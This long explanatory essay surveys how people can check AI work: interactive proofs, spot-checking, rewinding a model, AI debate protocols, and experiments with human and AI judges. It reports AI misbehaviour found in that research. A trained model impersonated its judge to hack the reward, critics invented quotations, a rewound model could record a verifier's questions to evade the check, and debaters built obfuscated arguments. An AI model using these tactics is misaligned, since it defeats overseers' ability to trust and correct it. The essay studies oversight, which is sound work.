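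Thaler recalls that early implementations would have taken trillions of years to prove even short computations. Proving has since become fast enough for public blockchains to use such proofs, though it still takes the prover a lot of computation. Most of these systems are strictly arguments rather than proofs, which means that convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing if some cryptographic assumption holds.

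Such methods can also certify that a particular language model produced a particular output from a particular input, as Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* This is useful to a customer who suspects a provider of secretly substituting a cheaper model. It doesn't help anyone decide whether the output is good advice, because the proof covers only the arithmetic inside the model.

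### Steps that only a person can judge

All these theorems require an exact description of the computation. At the end of sum-check, the verifier computes g(7, 5), even though the original question was only about inputs of 0 and 1. It can do this because g is a formula, which also has a value at 7. But suppose one step of the computation is to ask a lawyer whether a passage in a contract is enforceable. The question can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and the lawyer can answer yes or no. A string that starts with 7 doesn't encode a question, so the lawyer can't supply the value the verifier needs.

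Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long contract drafted by a language model. Every passage has to be right in a lawyer's judgement, but having a lawyer read all of it would be far too expensive for a single piece of training data. The goal is for the verifier to consult the lawyer a few times and get the rest of its assurance from the model. Theorists treat the lawyer as an oracle that both prover and verifier can query, and a laboratory test or the contents of the web can be treated the same way.

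IP = PSPACE does not give the verifier this, because the theorem does not relativize. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that the two classes differ when every party can query a random oracle, whose answers are like coin tosses fixed in advance. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, a view that Chen and colleagues quote with approval. This view seems right for work that rests on human judgement, but it is too strong for programs and formal mathematics, where people can often state exactly what they want.

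Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no protocol can handle every computation with a random oracle while sparing the verifier most of the queries. If the computation makes t queries to the oracle, the verifier must make a number proportional to t.

For example, suppose the contract has 200 passages, and the lawyer would approve all of them except passage 137. A dishonest prover claims that the whole contract is fine and answers every question as an honest prover would if the lawyer approved all 200. The verifier consults the lawyer about ten passages. Nothing in the conversation points to passage 137, so the verifier has a 95% chance of missing it. If it does, every message and answer it receives is the same as it would be for a flawless contract, which completeness requires it to accept, so it accepts this one too. Asking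 the prover more or better questions cannot help, because the prover will keep answering as though passage 137 were fine.

In the balls game and in sum-check, a lie eventually leads to a claim the verifier can test. Here the lie is about one fact that only the lawyer knows, and it contradicts nothing else. Barbara and colleagues show that the result still holds when the cheating prover has limited computing power, so cryptography does not solve the verifier's problem. They also show that when the prover supplies a witness for such a computation, its messages cannot in general be much shorter than the witness.

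Adding a second AI that argues against the first gets around the theorem as long as the second AI is honest, because it would then point to passage 137.

### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

The impossibility theorem uses computations in which a single answer can change the result. Chen and colleagues instead consider ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if 10,000 people are asked whether a translation is clear and 7,000 say yes, most answers will still be yes after any 5% of them are changed.

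In the simplest of their protocols, the prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle along with its answer. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from altering entries later. Next, the prover uses an ordinary argument system to show that the computation leads to the claimed output if the listed answers are correct. This step needs no oracle because the answers are already in the list. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself, rejecting if any revealed answer is wrong.

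If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, each spot check misses them with probability below 1 − ε, and t checks all miss with probability below (1 − ε)^t. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, so a list with too many errors gets through with probability at most about 13.5%. With ε at 5%, that means 40 checks, whether the computation made a thousand oracle queries or a million. If no more than a fraction ε are false, the verifier may well miss them, but by the definition of robustness they cannot have changed the output.

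Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, as they do in most research, and the designers want to avoid cryptographic assumptions. The prover can then change one early answer and keep all the later ones consistent with it. Chen and colleagues address this by having the prover send short checksums of each layer of answers at the start, but the number of oracle queries grows with the number of layers. They also give a protocol that makes a single oracle query and doesn't require robustness, for oracles that behave like a low-degree polynomial. This would suit a database, which can be rewritten in that form, but human judgement can't be.

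### Rewinding the prover

A verifier of an AI model can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask another, so the model answers each question with no memory of the others. Someone checking a stranger's server cannot do this. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this ability.

This helps because in efficient proofs the verifier usually reads only a few characters of a very long text. Sending the whole text takes a lot of communication, but if the prover keeps it and supplies characters on request, it can invent each one to fit the questions so far. Blockchain systems prevent this with cryptographic fingerprints. Guan and colleagues have the verifier restore the model to the moment when it settled on the text and ask for one character, then restore it again for the next. Because the restored model has no record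 of the earlier questions, it cannot fit its answers to them, so it can do no better than a prover that wrote the text down beforehand.

Their protocol works for any robust computation and needs no cryptography. The verifier makes a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε. After it reads the computation's description once, its work depends mainly on the length of the input and output. They see the lack of cryptography as an advantage because AI systems keep finding new attacks. They cite an October 2026 preprint that assumes the results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and uses them to derive a theoretically faster method for solving the elliptic-curve problem that protects much internet traffic.

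Rewinding works only if it erases every record of the verifier's earlier questions. Guan and colleagues say that the guarantee fails if the model can reach storage that the verifier does not restore. A model that can write to a file, send a message or change a website could record what the verifier asked and read it after being rewound. Erasing all such records is easy for a model that answers questions in isolation, but for an agent that does research with tools and an internet connection, it would mean rewinding the agent's entire environment.

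They tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from only six of an image's pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of the same image and checked whether more than half of its guesses matched a proposed digit. As the number of views rose from 2^8 to 2^26 (about 67 million), the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. Its chance of accepting a wrong answer was below one in a trillion.

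The number of checks hardly changes with size because it depends only on ε, which was about 0.31 at every size. With t = 76 checks, (1 − ε)^t is roughly 2^−41. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, even though direct evaluation was unusually fast here because the team had computed every answer of the classifier in advance. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

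The experiment shows that the protocol can be run, but it provides little evidence that the verifier needed a prover. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. They also chose the 50 images because the classifier's votes on them were lopsided enough. And they computed ε from the complete set of answers, which a real verifier would not have. Without knowing how close the vote was, a verifier cannot determine how many spot checks are enough.

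### Is a research argument robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that we can expect robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that flips when one judgement changes wasn't very reliable anyway. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Checking a sample works when a conclusion rests on many roughly equal pieces of evidence. If a review covers 300 drug trials that all point the same way, its conclusion will hold without a few of them, so a verifier can reread a random sample and rely on the rest. Much useful delegated work is like this, including labelling large datasets, summarising surveys and estimating how often a kind of fault occurs.

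A research argument is more often a chain. A proof with 200 steps fails if step 137 is wrong, and a case that a training method is safe fails if it depends on a false assumption about what the model learns. To have a 95% chance of including the one bad step in a random sample, the verifier has to read 190 of the 200 steps, which saves little work. Their own contract is also a chain, since every passage has to be right.

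Asking more people does not change this. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 200 passages and the majority decides. To hide one bad passage, the prover must misreport at least 51 of the 20,200 answers, or about one in 400. The verifier would need to ask lawyers more than 1,100 questions to catch the lie with 95% probability, while a single lawyer could judge the whole contract by answering 200. Majority voting protects the result against a careless lawyer, but the prover still needs to lie about only one step. However the extra judgements are divided, some step gets no more than the average number, and the prover can target that step.

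Formal proofs avoid this problem. Thaler describes results by which a mathematician could become confident of a theorem after reading a few symbols of a purported proof, if it is written in a special redundant format. The format spreads any error in one step across most of the text, so a few random checks are likely to find it. But each step must be exact logic, so the format can't encode a step like "a competent chemist would find this mechanism plausible".

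In practice, the verifier may also reject an honest prover. The theorems let the prover put every question to the oracle, but the protocol is meant to avoid asking people thousands of questions, so a model would have to predict their answers. If it predicts each answer correctly 99% of the time and the verifier makes 76 checks, all of them will agree only about 47% of the time, so the verifier will reject a truthful prover more often than not. Tolerating a few mismatches would help but would require more checks. The theory also treats the oracle as a fixed function, but two chemists may disagree, and the same chemist may give different answers at different times.

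When the computation is not robust, a prover can change the few answers that matter and still pass the spot checks, so the verifier may accept something false. A verifier who relies on robustness therefore needs evidence of it from somewhere other than the prover. The debate protocol in Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, needs a related condition, that small changes in the input probabilities do not change the result. When this condition fails, the protocol returns no answer, which is better for safety work than accepting a false one.

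Chiesa and colleagues avoid the robustness condition by having the oracle sign its answers. A laboratory digitally signs each measurement, or a doctor signs each judgement, and nobody else can forge the signature. The prover then shows that the signed answers together support the conclusion. Even a chain of 200 steps is quick to verify, assuming standard cryptography and an honest signer. The lawyer still has to judge all 200 passages, so this saves effort only when many people rely on the same judgements. It would suit a published experiment with a thousand readers better than a single draft contract.

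Without signatures, the verifier also has to see what it is judging. Chiesa and colleagues prove that proofs about oracle computations cannot in general keep the underlying data secret, even if the verifier can run longer than the original computation. In their example, a company wants to show a partner that a secret molecule passes every laboratory test. The partner needs a sample to order its own test, and the sample would reveal the molecule's structure.

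A researcher who wants checkable work from an AI system can sometimes ask for robustness by requiring several lines of evidence that do not share an assumption. The lines must be separate because the theorems protect the verifier from false reports of what the oracle said, not from an oracle that is wrong. Three hundred trials that all used the same faulty blood test would pass every spot check. Some claims, including most new ideas at first, have only one line of support. All these protocols also assume that the verifier knows which questions the computation asks and how the answers combine. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that nobody can write down in this form, and choosing which research to do next is one such task.

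## Does it help to have a second AI argue against the first?

In the contract example, a dishonest prover could hide one bad passage because nobody else was looking for it. Debate adds a second AI system that gains by finding it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems, typically copies of one model, play a zero-sum game in which they see the same question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. After enough of this training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

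Their first example is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement the judge can settle. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each debater attacks only the point that the other's answer currently depends on. A debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses.

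### Halving the disagreement

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16. There are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't want to test them all.

1. Alice has to divide her count between the two halves of the range. She says that four primes are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob disputes the upper half, which really contains two primes.
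3. Alice divides again, with one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the range from 12 to 15.
4. Alice says that one of the two is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the second of these.
5. Alice has to choose, and says 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

Four halvings settle a question about 16 numbers, and 50 would settle one about 2^50 numbers. The judge does one addition per halving and one primality test at the end. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no half with a false count to choose, and he would have lost on the final test.

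The same halving works for any computation. Alice states what the computer's memory holds halfway through the run, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until the dispute is down to a single step. A machine with a polynomial amount of memory can take at most an exponential number of steps without repeating itself, so a polynomial number of halvings is enough. Each statement is short because the memory is small. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play on both sides, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. To settle whether a player can always win a game, Alice and Bob play it, and the judge checks the rules and the final score for that one line of play out of ten billion.

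A debate ends on an ordinary piece of the original question, which a lawyer or a laboratory can answer. Single-prover proofs also reach PSPACE, but they don't end this way. Chen and colleagues note that the debate theorem therefore relativizes, meaning it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle.

### What debate takes for granted

The theorem assumes perfect play, so the debaters are equally able and Bob knows the true count for every range. Chen and colleagues doubt that real models will always be equally able, or that one of them will argue for the truth. If Alice is much stronger, Bob may miss her mistake. If both defend falsehoods, the judge can only choose between two false claims.

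Irving and colleagues answer that the rules don't force either debater to lie. Both may give the same answer, and each gains by exposing the other's lies, so the researchers hope that training will make honesty the winning strategy. This depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They also worry about the judge, because people tend to accept poor arguments for things they already believe, and an honest debater may need a premise that the judge rejects.

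### From a large program to a version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows a debate about a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program. One AI writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing its steps on that input. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library (a collection of code written by others), and says the library doesn't behave as the coder assumes. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can look up the version in a minute, without understanding the rest of the pull request.

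If the reviewer is wrong about the version, the judge has learned that one objection fails. That supports the whole pull request only if the reviewer would have raised a better objection if one existed. Debate makes the last question easy for the judge because the opponent searches for flaws.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people in every role. Debaters who knew physics argued about physics problems, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters were evasive or used words ambiguously. Barnes and Christiano then made debaters state explicit claims. They also let each side question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, so that a debater could not quietly change the meaning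 of a word later.

The dishonest debaters then found a strategy that these rules did not stop, called an obfuscated argument. They argued for a wrong answer in many plausible steps, at least one of which had to be false, without knowing which one. The honest debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong but could say only that there was a mistake somewhere.

The trick works even in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can decide, and asserts "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The debater can then split each assertion again with a new undecided statement, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, exactly one of them false. An opponent who picks a step at random has a one in 1,024 chance of finding it.

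Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example that uses the large primes from earlier sections. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a number is prime. The number is the product of two secret primes, and a fast test shows both debaters that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice can still easily lie that it is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, which is practically impossible.

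No simple rule for the judge solves this. If Bob loses whenever he can't locate the flaw, Alice's trick always works. But if he can win by insisting that there must be a flaw, he can defeat any long argument, including a true one. A judge who checks only a few steps usually can't tell a true argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is also right.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. This is worrying because they found the trick without looking for it, and a model trained to win debates might find it too. But they had not systematically shown the arguments to other physicists, who might have spotted the flaws, and their account does not show how often the trick would work.

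### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a version of debate in which Alice writes out her entire argument, instead of the debaters splitting claims as they go. Each step is small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob can find a false step because he can read them all. An honest debater needs only about as much computation as the argument takes, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

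Real judges disagree, so the protocol also handles answers that vary. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice searches for studies, discards those with clear flaws and combines the rest, recording every decision. When she discards a study, she estimates how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of raters reads the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree that it is flawed is close enough to 75%.

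The number of ratings does not depend directly on the number of steps, but it grows with the square of K, the most the final result can shift, in percentage points, if every rater's probabilities shift by one point. When many steps each matter, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method then saves no ratings. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a version the team checked in Lean uses different constants. If the lawyer's answers never vary, one question is enough.

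The main drawback is that someone has to write the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for the pull request, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a version of the argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If the length of the readable version grew with the square of the original's, a million steps of reasoning would become a trillion.

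### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which the same group introduced in 2025, goes back to splitting claims but no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Alice is rewarded in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she gets its direction right and penalized if she gets it wrong.

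Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument that needs ten subclaims to be true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with one of the ten being false. Alice bets that Bob has rated the fourth subclaim too low, and the judge rules on whether that subclaim is true. She gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She does no better by betting the other way, so Bob defeats the obfuscated argument without finding its flaw.

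Now suppose that the claim is true, Alice knows that all ten subclaims are true, and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. Whichever subclaim she picks is true, so she gains 0.1. Bob's estimate for the main claim was as wrong as it could be, but he loses little on any one subclaim because he divided the error among all ten. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes at each level, so that an honest Alice eventually wins back more than she lost.

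How much the stakes must rise depends on the argument's stability, written ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. This is because the majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the studies counted as favourable turn out not to be.

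If an argument splits claims into subclaims over d levels, training needs roughly ρ^d debates before it gives a useful signal. Splitting each claim into ten subclaims, three levels deep, gives 1,000 steps. If all of them must be true, ρ is about 10 and training needs about 1,000 debates, which is no better than having Bob pick steps at random. If ρ were 4 at every level, training would need about 64 debates.

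If the designers set ρ low and an honest Alice can defend a true claim only by a long chain, the protocol rejects her argument because it can't distinguish her chain from an obfuscated one. The guarantee against false claims doesn't depend on stability, so the risk with an unstable argument is that a true claim is rejected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

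The theorem's bound on Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at a level. For q subclaims it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims and a billion billion for twenty. Alice would therefore have to sort hundreds of drug studies into small groups, which could make the result less stable. The theorem also guarantees only that the payments push Alice towards correct answers on average over many debates. The payment in any one debate is only loosely related to whether she was right, so the protocol is better suited to training a model than to certifying a particular plan.

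The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. The preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others, and the proof did not work with that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the theorem and are now co-authors. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's own probability instead. It leaves experiments with language models to future work.

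### What judges did with debates

Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper included one small experiment. The judge was a digit classifier like the one in the rewinding experiment. It saw only six pixels of an image, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. An honest program and a lying one then took turns choosing pixels to support their answers. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. The result was encouraging, but neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater who uses words can lie about any of the evidence.

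The first experiments with language used reading comprehension, and in 2022 short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and that many human judges erred because the consultant obscured the evidence. The debaters could also read a text that the judge could not see, so part of the benefit came from quoting it. A 2024 study that let AI judges see everything the debaters saw found smaller and less consistent gains.

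Later experiments tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and judges with strong prior beliefs. With debate, people judged 70.1% of claims correctly, while AI judges that imitated people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found almost the reverse. They recruited 507 people and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific developments such as mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read an argument and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from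 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%, the level expected by chance. When groups voted, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped these people, but more than four in ten individual judges still chose the false statement afterwards. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

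The AI judges mostly started with better answers, and debate helped some and hurt others. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate exposes a judge who may already be right to a persuasive false argument, which can hurt a weak judge more than the true argument helps it.

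People are vulnerable to this too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) asked human judges to explain their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence were right more often, although the sample was small. But no way of reasoning protected judges from arguments designed to exploit their biases.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They used programming problems and abstract visual puzzles that a computer can mark. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of that model critiqued it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and neither debater had to defend an answer it thought false, which made consultancy a fairer comparison than in earlier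 studies.

Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and had no effect for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The critic in those pairs was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

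Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one critique provided most of the benefit. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the judge's power comes from many rounds of narrowing a disagreement. These debates worked more like peer review, with a reviewer who knew more than the editor. Such a reviewer helps only if somebody other than the judge can already check the work well. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the stronger side got stronger.

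### Training with debate

All of those experiments used debate only to help a judge decide. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's ratings serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning high ratings without doing the task well. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They withheld the correct answers from the judge and used them to measure what was happening.

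When the judge alone set the reward, the model learned to fool it. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's ratings rose. With a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

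However, the critic needed limits. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them, though letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic learned very slowly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training by default produces critics that fool the judge, unless designers limit what critics can do.

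None of these experiments used an open-ended task, such as judging a research plan or a design, because the researchers needed questions with known answers to tell whether the judge was right. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. both leave less clear-cut work to future experiments, and Kenton's team expects persuasive but empty arguments to be harder to detect there. Carro et al. ran debates on subjective questions in 2025 and found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. But subjective questions have no answer key, so the experiment couldn't show whether the judges' preferences were right.

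## Why might research, strategy and design be as hard to check as to do?

Like subjective questions, most of the work that people would like to delegate has no answer key. Nobody can look up whether a company chose the right product or whether a research programme is heading somewhere useful. Wentworth has made most of the arguments that judging such work takes about as much knowledge as doing it. Christiano, Shah and several readers have replied to him, mainly in two long online threads.

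### The buyer does not know where to look

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth explains why the flaws in his household goods persist. He would pay to remove most of them, but he doesn't notice them when he buys, so a manufacturer that spent money removing one would gain no customers. He expects AI systems that do alignment research to produce work that is bad in the same way, because the people who order it don't know what to look for.

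One of Wentworth's examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools its hot parts with air from the room and blows that air out of the window. Warm air then leaks into the house to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. A two-hose model avoids this by cooling those parts with outdoor air. The owner of a single-hose machine feels the cold air from the front but doesn't notice warm air seeping in under a door. Wentworth and Christiano debated at length how bad this problem is. They also discussed at length how poor the energy ratings for portable units are.

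The flaw takes two sentences to explain, and a buyer who knows the explanation could confirm the flaw by holding a strip of tissue paper to the gap under the door. The debate was about how much the flaw matters, which is harder to check than whether it exists. Shah said neither he nor Christiano thought the episode had much bearing on alignment.

Readers who sided with Christiano gave everyday examples like the comfortable chair. One reader could tell that a water bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, but could not have made either. Another had looked into popular products and, unlike Wentworth, mostly found clever features they had never noticed. This reader added that a buyer with little time should expect to miss some improvements. Wentworth replied that every product has some properties that are easy to check and that buyers usually get those, but that these properties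 seldom include everything that matters.

He also suspects that the engineers who design these products often know about the flaws, which helps his opponents' case. He says most of the software engineers he knows at big technology companies will happily explain what is wrong with their employer's software. In such cases somebody can check the work but has little reason to tell the person paying for it. A second expert, paid to find fault as in debate, could provide much of that missing information.

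Wentworth thinks his claim can be tested, but that testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many ordinary objects. One reader had done this for pens and thought Wentworth was right. Another objected that the best pen depends on the user. This reader lends pens out and wants cheap, leakproof ones with a visible ink level, while a calligrapher wants something else.

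### Nobody has written down what counts as good

Wentworth imagines shopping for the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He can't write a test for this that a computer could apply to the candidates. Even a perfect simulation of him wouldn't help, because what he says he wants and what he chooses both differ from what he values in the long run. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

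He offered this as an example of a problem outside NP, and a reader answered that it isn't a problem in that sense. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is probably outside NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every assignment. Nobody can describe even a slow way to find the best refrigerator. If somebody could write a function that quickly scored any refrigerator, the task would be easy, because a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the highest. The task lacks a definition of "best", and more computing power would not supply one.

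This reply is correct, but it doesn't help people who want to delegate such work, because it means that complexity theory can't show whether the work is easy to check. Interactive proofs and debate both end in a small question that somebody can answer, but in research, strategy and design the small questions may be as undefined as the large one.

People can often judge well without a definition. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, though an exact rule for what counts as a bus would be hard to write. One of Wentworth's readers thought values work like this. The reader argued that it is much easier to tell whether a situation is good than to bring it about, and that social reformers get into trouble when they see that a norm is bad and assume that designing a better one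 will be just as easy. Another reader replied that even after living with a big decision, such as moving to another country or changing jobs, people often wonder whether it was a good one.

In much design work, people figure out what they want while they are checking the result. One reader described a customer who asks a programmer for an app with only a vague idea of what it should do. The customer can see that the first version is wrong but may still not know what to ask for instead. Each rejected version can teach the customer something about what they want. A good programmer also raises questions the customer hadn't thought of, but if a careless one doesn't, the customer has no way of knowing what was missed.

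Writing out a definition of what you want can take as much work as producing it. Wentworth describes a contractor who sends him a large piece of C code. Formal verification tools can prove that a program meets its specification, but he says that writing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the program. The effort needed to write a specification varies a great deal by task. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is one line: the output must contain the same items in order. There is no such one-line specification for "an app that my staff will like using" or "a useful research agenda".

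### The evidence lies outside the work

A task can also have a clear goal and still be hard to check, a distinction drawn in *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 essay on testing AI systems. Wentworth's example is a paper reporting that FoxO, a family of proteins that switch genes on and off, controls inflammation during an operation that reshapes the skull. The claim is either true or false. A reader can look for clumsy fabrication or for signs that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. But Wentworth says the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is basically right.

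Honest, competent research can produce false findings that even a careful referee cannot detect by reading the papers. Suppose laboratories test 100 hypotheses, of which ten are true. Each experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and finds a nonexistent one 5% of the time. On average, the laboratories will report eight true effects and between four and five false ones, so more than a third of the reported effects will be false even though nobody made a mistake.

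*LLM verification* (2025) separates internal properties, such as whether an essay is well organised, which human judgement settles, from external properties, such as whether a drug works, which depend on facts about the world. AI systems that read and write well make internal properties easy to check. External ones remain hard to check, so readers will rely more on the author's reputation. Some easy checks only seem to test external properties. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists web search among the tasks that are easy to verify, because a user can click on a link to see whether an AI system invented it. The click shows that the page exists, but the user still has to find out whether its content is right.

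Even a clear result may not show who did good work. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their part correctly. He makes a connector, and the product fails after launch. Finding out which parts failed would be a large and expensive project, so he may never learn whether his connector was at fault.

Suppose that each of the 100 people gets their part right 99% of the time. The product then works with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A success would show that everyone got their part right, but a failure only raises the chance that any particular worker made a mistake from 1% to about 1.6%.

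Engineers usually deal with this by testing each part before they assemble the whole, and they can run most software thousands of times. Wentworth's example assumes a single expensive launch, which fits a space probe or a drug programme better than it fits most of what people now ask AI systems to do. It also fits research where many assumptions must all hold and the only full test comes at the end.

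### The value of a part depends on the whole

The reader who could review a colleague's finished feature but could not say whether it was the right feature also described getting lost when a colleague walks over and writes the next step of a half-finished program. Even after an explanation, the reader would rather have written the step alone. So the difficulty of checking doesn't grow steadily with the size of the work. A single step is hard to judge, a whole feature is fairly easy, and the choice of feature and the company's direction are hard again.

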